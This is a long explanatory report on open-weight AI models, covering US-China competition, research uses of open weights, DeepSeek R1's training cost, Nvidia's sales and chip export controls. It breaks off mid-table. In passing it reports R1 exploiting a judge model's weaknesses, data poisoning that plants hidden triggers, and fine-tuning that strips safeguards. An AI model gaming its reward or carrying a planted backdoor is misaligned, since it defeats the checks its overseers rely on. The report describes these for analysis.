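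In April 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, about their use of Chinese models, MeriTalk reported. Their committees, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), published the results of their investigation on 20 November. They concluded that American companies were turning to Chinese models because of their price, easy customisation and near-frontier performance, and that no American open model could compete on both price and performance.

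Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, a low threshold for a company of its size, so all 25 together could have cost as little as $125,000. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so this kind of use would not show up in spending figures.

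Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) points out that the committees called their cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". The committees chose companies already known to use Chinese models, so the cases can't show how many American businesses do the same. But large companies are trusting these models with customers, which takes more confidence than downloading them.

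Garbarino and Moolenaar compare American companies' use of Chinese models to the spread of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. American networks bought the equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing. The committees themselves accept that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China, and Alibaba can't switch off a copy of Qwen that Airbnb already has. But people can rename a model and build it into other products, so it may be harder to find than a radio on a mast. DoorDash also estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months.

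*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the chairmen's 12 recommendations, which include government support for an American open-weight alternative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Zuckerberg agrees with supporting an American alternative, but he opposes restricting foreign open models in general because he says it would leave Americans with worse AI. He wants Washington to loosen its rules on training data and distillation instead. Meta would benefit from looser rules, but opposing a ban goes against its narrow interest, since a ban would remove its strongest open competitors.

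Lambert ranks Meta's new model, Muse Spark Open, above GLM-5.2 but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He thinks that it and Reflection's Beam, another new American model, roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without those two, by his count, more than 20 Chinese open models were better than the best Western one. By early December, Amazon's Ergo was ahead of both Muse Spark Open and Beam.

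Lambert also says that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and quality. If so, a preference for Chinese suppliers does not explain why developers left Llama, and a competitive Llama 4 might have kept many of them.

### Did closing American models keep them from China?

Zuckerberg's argument in 2024 was mainly about theft. He said that a model's weights fit on a small drive, that China is good at espionage, and that most technology companies could not stop it from stealing them. He concluded that if models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the best ones, while universities and start-ups went without.

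Since then American officials and the House committees have mostly accused Chinese companies of distillation instead. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to help build Kimi K3, by methods that were "covert" but not necessarily illegal, according to Chan and O'Brien. The Chinese government calls such accusations "groundless". Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Washington confronts China’s open-source models* that American AI companies see the resulting models as "essentially stolen goods".

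If the accusations are true, competitors can learn from a model's answers even when its weights are closed, and Zuckerberg was right about the outcome but wrong that theft was the likely method. A developer that distils a model still has to train its own, whereas a thief would have a finished copy.

Closing the models may also have slowed Chinese companies. Yusuf Mahmood told the Select Committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese firms were running an illicit, state-backed campaign to extract American technology. He also said that people generally considered China's best models about seven months behind. Closed weights can explain only part of that gap, because American limits on chip sales also contributed. But Chinese developers can use an openly released model immediately, and researchers linked to the Chinese military built a tool on a Llama model that Meta had published.

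China also has reasons to be wary of taking American models. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China's incentives were mixed. Studies have shown that as few as 250 planted documents can give a model a hidden trigger, and leaked Anthropic code included a routine for poisoning models built to copy Anthropic's product. Even so, Lohn said, China was trying to acquire American expertise, hardware and models.

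The evidence is mixed for the other half of Zuckerberg's claim, that closed models would put America at a disadvantage. According to Brookings, American companies earn far more direct revenue from closed models than Chinese companies earn from open ones. But American businesses that want to run and alter their own models have often had to choose a Chinese one, much as he feared.

### Open models without Llama

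A defender of the letter can argue that Zuckerberg was right about open models but wrong about which one would succeed. DoorDash, Airbnb and Lindy chose open models for the reasons he gave, lower cost and the freedom to modify them, and open models handled most of OpenRouter's traffic by mid-2026. That was later than a turning point in July 2024 would suggest, but Linux took many years to displace Unix, and Unix vendors kept making money for much of that time. Linux also never displaced Windows on most desktop computers. The comparison could still be fair if open models end up doing most routine work while companies pay for closed ones on the hardest tasks, as DoorDash already does.

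A sceptic can reply that Zuckerberg promised more than popularity in his letter. By his account, Linux won because it became better than the closed systems, but open models are still months behind closed ones. OpenRouter's figures can't show that most developers everywhere mainly use open models. If American officials are right about distillation, some of the best open models also depend on closed ones for part of their training, whereas Linux never depended on closed systems in this way. Meta, which made the prediction, now keeps its own best models closed.

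The sceptic is more convincing on the comparison with Linux, though the defender is closer to the truth about what developers wanted. Open models are popular, but each leading family still depends, as Llama did, on one company's willingness to pay for the next training run and publish the result. The House committees report that Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. If Moonshot stopped publishing Kimi's weights, users could keep and fine-tune the versions they have. But someone else would have to pay for a large new training run to produce a much stronger successor, and the existing models would fall further behind the frontier in the meantime.

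## Did open weights bring the research and innovation benefits that were promised?

Researchers got much of what developers promised them. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) found more than 15,000 papers on language technology that used Meta's open models, and some kinds of research are hardly possible without weights. The economic benefit is less certain. A widely repeated figure of about $25 billion a year, from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), measures savings that buyers could have made but didn't. The paper puts the savings they did make at $350 million to $1.23 billion.

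### What the developers promised

Meta offered LLaMA in 2023 as a smaller model for researchers who lacked the computing power to train or run larger ones. The technical paper, *LLaMA* (2023), expressed hope that this would help make models more robust and less toxic and biased. DeepSeek promised in *DeepSeek-R1* that its smaller distilled models would be "a valuable resource" for understanding how models reason at length. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) promised lower barriers for emerging markets and small organisations, and faster safety research.

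A researcher who needs only a model's answers can get them through a chatbot or an API. Weights matter to someone who wants to examine or alter the model's internal calculations, retrain it without asking permission, or run exactly the same version years later.

### Circuits in GPT-2

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model computes its answers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the smallest GPT-2 finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name (here, Mary) a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

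This version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. To find the ones that mattered, the team gave the model a sentence and replaced one head's output with that head's output for a similar sentence about three unrelated people. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, the head was important. The team then worked backwards from the answer, looking for earlier heads that influenced the ones already found.

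The resulting circuit has 26 attention heads and works in three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer later heads away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name into the answer. The circuit also includes backup heads that take over when researchers disable the usual name-copying ones, and heads that push against the right answer, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. The explanation failed the team's hardest tests, so it still lacks parts of the mechanism.

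Nobody could do this experiment through an ordinary API, which returns text but gives no access to individual heads. The research has continued. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reported that the circuit also handles variants of the sentence that seemed likely to break it, using the same heads with a few extra connections. *MechRL* (2026) describes a program that learned to find circuits for twelve behaviours in the same small model.

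It is less clear how much studying GPT-2 reveals about modern models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 alongside Llama 3.1 8B but cautions that the older model may work in a qualitatively different way. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports that the circuits for three tasks were concentrated in one or two attention heads in models whose heads share some of their parts. In models with fully separate heads, such as GPT-2, the circuits were spread over tens or hundreds of heads.

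All the GPT-2 experiments described here used the smallest version, which OpenAI published in February 2019 while it withheld the largest. The staged release therefore didn't delay this work, which didn't depend on the full model's release that November.

### Toxicity and safety research on Llama

Much of the research that Meta promised on bias and toxicity didn't need weights. *TrustGPT* (2023) measured the toxicity of eight models, including LLaMA and several of its derivatives, and tested ChatGPT in the same way without its weights. But LLaMA's weights let outsiders fine-tune it in different ways, so others could see how much the fine-tuning mattered. Alpaca and Vicuna were both built from LLaMA, yet Alpaca was the least toxic of the eight and Vicuna was among the more toxic.

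By 2025 open and closed models had similar toxicity scores, according to *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025). This doesn't show that research on LLaMA made models less toxic, because the developers of closed models were also working to reduce toxicity.

Open weights have contributed more clearly to research on how easily safety training can be removed. Casper and colleagues review experiments in which fine-tuning removed a model's safeguards, sometimes even when the training data was harmless. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, adds that standard tests often miss this accidental loss of safeguards. This matters to any hospital or bank that adapts a model, because it could weaken the safeguards without noticing.

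Even this research didn't always require open weights. Casper and colleagues note that several of the experiments used services that let customers fine-tune closed models. But a provider can reject harmful training data, which researchers need to learn what an attacker could do. Gudibande and colleagues also relied on open base models for their 2023 study, which found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its style better than its knowledge.

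### What R1 taught other developers

DeepSeek published the method it used to train R1 as well as the weights. It began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which learned to reason by trial and error. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each answer a reward r for being correct and following the required format, and then compared it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

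Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the other 12 earn nothing, and all follow the format, so format can be ignored. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Correct answers get a larger boost when they are rarer. Nobody has to write example solutions for this training.

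R1-Zero's accuracy on a school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. But DeepSeek reported that the answers mixed languages and were hard to read, so it added further training stages to make R1. When DeepSeek used another model to judge R1's answers, too much training led R1 to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so DeepSeek used that kind of reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

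*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, explains that DeepSeek used simple rules first, while the model's reasoning was still fragile, and added learned judges once it was more solid. Other developers could learn all this from DeepSeek's paper alone, so DeepSeek could have provided this benefit without releasing the weights.

Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1's weights with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier, and cite work by the interpretability company Goodfire as an example. But weights don't reveal how a model was made. Dong and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models often withhold training data and other important details, so outsiders can run the models but not recreate them.

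### How much research uses open models?

Dong and colleagues searched 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. Among papers from 2023 onwards, 53.6% used at least one open-weight language model. Over the whole period, 15,126 papers used one of Meta's models and 3,815 used one of DeepSeek's.

Most of this research used small models. The median size was 8 billion parameters, and the ten most common sizes did not include those of Llama 3.1 405B or the full R1. Hardware explains much of this. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card, while one with 405 billion takes up 810 gigabytes. Meta's small models therefore largely fulfilled its promise to researchers without large computers.

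The promise held up less well for poorer countries. In 2025, countries where the share of papers using open-weight models was 10 percentage points higher had about 32% higher GDP per person on average. The link between GDP per person and the use of closed models was weaker that year and not statistically significant. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because closed models are available as paid services that require no local hardware. The evidence is only correlational, and most of the data predates gpt-oss, but it casts doubt on OpenAI's argument that free weights lower barriers in emerging markets.

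Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, looked beyond language technology and found 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models in their research. Papers that used a single model family better indicate which one researchers prefer, because many of the papers that used several were comparing models. The last column combines the two groups.

| Model family | Papers using only this family, 2026 | Papers using several families, 2026 | All papers, 2026 |
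|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

*The first two columns are shares of each group of papers, January to June.*

The gpt-oss figure amounts to about 2,000 papers in six months. Dunivin expects it to rise, since papers appear long after their experiments. These figures overstate how much research depended on the weights, because they include papers by researchers who used an open model through an online service. The DeepSeek row also covers the company's other models, so it isn't a count for R1 alone.

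Dunivin also doubts that researchers choose open models for the sake of openness. In 2026, among papers that used a single model family, 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China, after adjusting for research field. Papers from Chinese institutions were no more likely than the others to use non-Chinese open models. Price, quality or familiarity probably explains the choice better than a commitment to open science, though researchers can benefit from having the weights whatever their reasons.

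One benefit of open weights is that researchers can repeat each other's experiments. Meta had said that LLaMA would make it easier to check other people's work. Of the 20,575 papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, about a third used at least one that the company had shut down by June 2026. In 1,348 papers, all of those closed models had been shut down. Anyone who kept a copy of Llama 2 can still run it, because Meta can't withdraw it. Critics concerned about misuse object to this same permanence. Dong and colleagues used an open Google model to read the papers and recorded the exact version, so others can repeat the analysis with the same model. Other researchers are often less careful, and 19% of the mentions of open models leave out the size.

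Restricted access might have served many of these researchers. Meta's original plan gave approved applicants LLaMA's weights, which are enough to study circuits or retrain the model, though Meta would have decided who missed out. Researchers have also proposed vetted access to closed models, but Dong and colleagues write that, in practice, only large corporations can use versions without safety filters. Restricted access could probably have provided much of the benefit, but companies have offered too little of it to confirm this.

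Open weights are less helpful to scientists who just want the best available assistant. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) praises open models for their low cost and privacy but finds them less useful than frontier models for theoretical physics. It warns that universities would disadvantage physicists by making them rely on open models alone.

### The $25 billion estimate

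Nagle and Yue based their estimate on 14 weeks of data from OpenRouter in the summer of 2025. For each closed model in use, they looked for an open one that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark, then calculated what customers would have saved by switching. For example, an open Qwen model outscored GPT-4.1 on two tests at about a tenth of the price. R1 and gpt-oss-120b were also among the main alternatives. The median saving across their calculations was 70.6% of spending. They applied this to an estimate of the whole 2025 market from the investment firm Menlo Ventures:

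0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion

To estimate what open models were already saving people, they asked how much more their users would have paid for the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The answer was between 1.0% and 3.5% of total spending:

0.010 × $35.1 billion ≈ $350 million

0.035 × $35.1 billion ≈ $1.23 billion

Both estimates assume that OpenRouter's customers, who account for about 1% of the market, behave like everyone else. The larger one also leaves out the cost of switching, which can be significant, according to Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* A company may have built a system around a closed model, or have good reasons to trust its supplier more, so some of the $24.8 billion isn't available to save.

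The smaller estimate probably understates the total benefit. It leaves out people who run models on their own computers or fine-tune them, as well as any pressure that free alternatives put on the prices of closed models. It is also out of date, because open models' share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 20% during the study to a majority by mid-2026.

The paper's opening acknowledgements name no funder. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, so readers may reasonably suspect some sympathy for open models. But the paper reports a small realised benefit alongside a large missed one, which isn't the most flattering result for those models. *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) introduced an earlier Linux Foundation report that Meta commissioned. That report gathered existing evidence about open-source AI, so it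 isn't an independent measurement of what Llama contributed.

Individual savings can be large. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer who estimated that an hour of AI-assisted programming cost about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. More systematically, *The Price of Progress* (2025) compared how much models cost to run on a difficult science test with how many errors they made. Open models offered the best value at low and medium prices, while closed ones made the fewest errors.

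A low price per answer doesn't guarantee a low total cost, as *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out about searching software for security flaws. A company that runs its own model has to pay for computers, engineers and checking its answers. If the cheaper model raises more false alarms, the extra checking can cancel out the saving. A fair comparison would measure the cost of the whole job at the same quality.

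There is little direct evidence on whether open weights created start-ups or made workers more productive. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that such studies were limited and turned to comparisons with open-source software, which one study projected would contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. That figure is weak evidence about AI models, because people build and improve them differently from open-source software.

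Some of the benefit also went to competitors. For example, DeepSeek built some of its distilled R1 models on Llama. People who used those models still gained, but the benefit to competitors helps explain why, by Jamison and Yu's estimate, a company's short-term gains from openness cover less than half of its costs.

### Three million downloads a month

gpt-oss-120b is downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, but it could have far fewer users because one user can download it many times. A company that tests its software on 100 temporary machines a day, each of which downloads a fresh copy of the model, would add about 3,000 downloads a month. A thousand such companies could account for the whole figure, even if nobody asked the model a question.

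Download counts can also understate use, because one download may serve many customers and people can share copies through other sites. Casper and colleagues say that open models are hard to track, which makes it harder to weigh their harms against their benefits. Neither supporters nor critics can count what people do with the models in private, whether it is useful work or misuse.

### Did the critics deny the benefits?

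Most critics of open release accepted that it had benefits. The senators acknowledged them in their 2023 letter to Meta. Casper and colleagues, who describe the risks at length, say that open weights allow more research and spread power more widely. Özcan and colleagues write that open models "enable breakthrough research", but want developers to publish advanced ones only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks.

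The popularity of small models in research partly supports this position. If developers had published their small models and withheld the largest, most of the papers Dong and colleagues counted could probably still have been written. But researchers who want to study dangerous abilities need a model that has them, which is why R1 was valuable for safety research. The small models also owe part of their quality to large ones, as R1's distilled versions do. A developer could still publish distilled versions while keeping the large model private, but outsiders could not make their own from its weights or check the original.

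## What happened to compute demand and export controls after DeepSeek-R1?

DeepSeek-R1 made many investors fear that AI companies would need fewer chips, but chip sales kept growing. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, doubled its quarterly revenue in the year to October 2026. It is unclear whether cheaper AI caused the growth, because companies were already planning huge data centres before R1. The dispute over American export controls, which limit the chips Chinese companies can buy, is still unresolved. The controls did not stop Chinese developers from building strong models, but Chinese companies now report serious shortages, and the United States closed a large gap in its rules only in November 2026.

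### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek made R1 by giving further training to a model called V3, which it had released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's training cost at $5.576 million. This isn't a sum that DeepSeek paid anyone. The company counted the hours its chips had run and multiplied them by an assumed rental price:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

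About 96% of those hours went into the first stage of training, in which V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Most of the rest went into training it to handle longer documents.

The number of hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size and design should take about 2.5 million hours. V3 needs relatively little computing to train partly because, like R1, it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips, about 11 times as many as V3, and performed similarly or worse.

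But the figure covers only one successful training run. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs of individual design choices. It also excludes salaries and the training that turned V3 into R1. The run used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth roughly $1 billion. If that report is right, the run used about 4% of the company's chips.

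In the January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei argued that people were wrong to compare DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure with the billions in other companies' total budgets. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's best models at the time, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Amodei also thought V3's cost was about what one should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling fourfold each year, and American companies had developed their comparable models about a year earlier. He judged V3 to be somewhat worse than those models, enough to make it about half as expensive again. A normal rate of progress would then make V3 cheaper by a factor of:

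4 × 2 = 8

If Sonnet cost $40 million, for example, a model on this trend would cost $5 million. Both factors are Amodei's own estimates, so the close match with DeepSeek's figure is weak evidence. The stronger, broader point is that developers had been cutting costs quickly for years, and this time a Chinese company was the first to show the next cut.

### The crash of 27 January 2025

DeepSeek had published its cost figure a month before the crash, and most investors had paid little attention. Then it released R1, which it said was as good as OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's app also overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded in Apple's App Store. Amodei suspected that R1 attracted so much attention partly because users could read its reasoning, while OpenAI hid o1's.

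On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 16.86%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Shares in other chip companies, including Broadcom and TSMC, also fell sharply. Investors reasoned that if a small Chinese company could match OpenAI for a few million dollars, American companies might not need to spend billions on Nvidia's chips.

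A falling share price is an imprecise prediction of demand. Investors value a company by the profits they expect over many years, so they can sell because they expect slower growth, even if they don't expect sales to shrink. The crash, which Amodei called "baffling", therefore suggests only that investors expected less demand for AI chips than they had the week before.

### Would cheaper AI mean more spending?

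On the day of the crash, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagreed with the pessimists. "As AI gets more efficient and accessible, we will see its use skyrocket," he wrote, calling this the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal use, because cheaper steam power would encourage people to build more engines (Northeastern University). Bank of America analysts made a similar prediction about AI the next day, but only for "the longer term" (Fortune, 2025).

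The outcome Nadella and the Bank of America analysts described is possible but not inevitable. A lower price raises total spending only if people buy enough extra units to more than offset the price cut. If a firm buys 1,000 machine-written summaries at $1 each and the price drops to 10 cents, it has to buy more than 10,000 before its spending rises. If it buys 6,000, it spends $600 instead of $1,000.

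A tenfold drop was a realistic example in early 2025. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* noted that DeepSeek planned to charge other firms less than a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude. Economists describe how strongly buyers respond to such a cut with a number called the price elasticity of demand, e. If e stays the same throughout, a tenfold price cut changes spending by a factor of:

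10^e ÷ 10 = 10^(e − 1)

When e is 0.8, use grows about 6.3 times and spending falls by 37%. When e is 1.2, use grows about 15.8 times and spending rises by 58%. Nadella's prediction about use could therefore come true even if the industry earned less. Microsoft sells computing power, so he also had an interest in the more optimistic version, in which spending rises. The Economist's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* observed that the paradox had comforted Silicon Valley's bosses.

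Demand for chips can also rise while spending on AI falls. For example, a developer might cut its price tenfold when better engineering has reduced the computing needed for each answer only fivefold, accepting a smaller profit to cover the difference. If customers then buy seven times as many answers, they spend 30% less than before, but the developer needs 40% more computing (7 ÷ 5 = 1.4). Nvidia could therefore benefit from a price war that hurt the developers who use its chips.

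Two other mechanisms could raise demand for chips even without the Jevons paradox. Reasoning models such as R1 need more computing for each answer because they write out their working first. Nvidia made this point on the day of the crash, when it praised R1 as a "perfect example" of the technique. Amodei pointed to training instead. He expected companies to spend every saving on building smarter models, because these were so valuable, and he predicted that training budgets would keep rising.

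### Nvidia's sales after R1

The pessimists were wrong about chip sales, at least up to October 2026. Nvidia reported the following results.

| | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $57.0 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Data centre revenue | About $51 billion | $107.6 billion |

*The 2025 data centre figure follows from the 110% growth that Nvidia reported.*

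Nvidia's customers don't seem to be planning to cut spending either. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, puts sales to the largest cloud companies at $60.1 billion for the quarter. This is the kind of capital spending that investors had expected DeepSeek to make unnecessary. Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the same quarter, which suggests that it doesn't expect orders to fall sharply soon.

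Some of this growth would certainly have happened without R1. The $500 billion Stargate data centre project was already public when the market crashed (Fortune, 2025), and Amodei wrote that companies were already planning multibillion-dollar training runs. But plans from January 2025 are unlikely to explain all of the growth. At its October 2026 rate of sales, Nvidia's data centre business takes in $500 billion in about 14 months. Even if Stargate had spent its whole budget on Nvidia's chips, other customers would have had to buy a great deal more.

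Companies therefore probably raised their spending plans after R1, though not necessarily because of it. AI models became much more capable in 2025 and 2026, and customers paid for the new abilities. By August 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was nearly twice Menlo Ventures' estimate for the whole 2025 market. The coal Jevons wrote about stayed the same as engines improved, but AI models became more capable as well as more efficient, so a rise in spending doesn't show whether buyers were responding to lower prices or to better models.

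Nadella forecast the direction of compute demand correctly, but whether he was right about the cause is undecided. Amodei's account, in which DeepSeek's costs followed an existing trend, makes it harder still to credit R1 with the growth. If he is right, other developers would soon have reached similar costs anyway, and R1 brought the effect forward by months at most. The crash would also be harder to justify, since investors who had allowed for that trend had little reason to sell.

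### Had export controls failed?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and R1 started an argument about whether the policy worked. Two days after the crash, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers were learning to do more with less computing power. It added that overly broad controls would reduce American companies' sales while doing little for American leadership in AI.

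Amodei replied that the controls had never been meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek had a mixture of three Nvidia chips. The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023, and the weaker H20 was still legal in January 2025. The H100, the best of the three, had been banned from the start, so any that DeepSeek owned had probably been smuggled. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied with the rules. Amodei took the mixture as a sign that the controls were working, because without them DeepSeek would have bought only H100s.

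In the same essay, Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China could get millions too, both countries would have such AI. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would have it alone, at least for a while. Amodei thought smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of chips but not $100 billion worth.

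### Washington's changing rules

For most of the next two years, Washington did not follow Amodei's advice to ban the H20. It banned the chip in April 2025, but reversed the ban that summer and later allowed sales of a much stronger chip, the H200.

| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| 2022 | First controls: H100 banned, H800 allowed |
| October 2023 | H800 banned |
| April 2025 | H20 banned |
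| Summer 2025 | H20 ban reversed |
| Late 2025 | President Trump says he will allow H200 sales to approved customers |
| January 2026 | Officials begin reviewing H200 applications case by case |
| 19 November 2026 | New limits on renting American chips through data centres abroad |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the H200 sales for months, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason and left them out of its forecast.

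Nvidia's sales to China made up only about 2% of its data centre revenue that quarter, partly because the Chinese government held chips back. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. At about $20,000 each, the price Amodei's figures imply for a chip of that generation, the shipment would be worth $12 billion, five times what Nvidia sold to China in the quarter. This weakens the argument that export controls reduce American sales, because Beijing could still reject the chips in favour of Chinese ones even if Washington lifted every restriction.

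The November rule addresses a workaround that Amodei's essay did not mention, in which a Chinese company that can't import a chip rents one in Malaysia over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using such rentals to get around existing limits. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) A data centre abroad now needs an American licence if it uses advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.

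Renting had become a very large exception. Kok and colleagues report an analyst's estimate that data centres abroad supplied about 30% of Chinese firms' AI computing power. They also cite a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that this rented capacity would equal about one million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. If both estimates are right, Chinese firms' total computing power at the end of 2026, without the new rule, would have been equal to:

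1 million ÷ 0.30 ≈ 3.3 million H100s

By this rough calculation, China as a whole could already use "millions of chips" when the rule took effect. That looks like a failure by Amodei's own test, although he had specified well-enforced controls, which the US government had not tried. The chips were also spread over many competing companies, whereas he expected several American companies to have millions each.

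Smuggling is harder to measure. In November 2026 one firm was under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, Technopolis News reported. Democrats in Congress were also looking into Nvidia's sales to China and the administration's licensing of them, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*. Neither investigation establishes how many chips reached China illegally. Legal renting at this scale gave Chinese companies less reason to smuggle chips.

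### Shortages in China

Some of the best evidence that the controls had an effect comes from DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. In 2024, before V3 and R1, he said that money had "never been the problem" for the company and that the bans on advanced chips were. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes this remark and still concludes that controls can't completely stop a country from developing models near the frontier. Both can be true because a chip shortage can slow a company without stopping it.

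By late 2026, several of China's largest technology companies were describing similar problems. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China" and that Tencent's next generation of models could take longer to develop. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

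Chinese-made chips can't yet replace those from Nvidia, which supplied 55% of China's AI chips in 2025. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the newest chips.

DeepSeek is nevertheless trying to switch to Chinese chips for training. In September 2026, more than a year and a half after R1, The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that Liang had told investors that training models on more Chinese chips was a major priority. He expected Huawei to start delivering chips suitable for training as early as the fourth quarter. A month later, The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reported that the two companies were working together to design future chips.

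The shortages had not yet put Chinese models much further behind American ones. Amodei had written that R1 appeared at an unusual moment, when reasoning models were new and several companies could make good ones cheaply. He predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone spent more on them. That had not happened by December 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed model. In late November, Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), an AFP story, still described Chinese laboratories as creeping closer to their American rivals. Distillation from American models may explain part of this, but Amodei's forecast did not allow for it because he deliberately left it out of his argument.

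### Why both sides can claim the same facts

Critics and supporters of the controls mostly agree about what happened. They disagree about the counterfactual, a world without the controls.

| Fact | A critic's explanation | A supporter's explanation |
|---|---|---|
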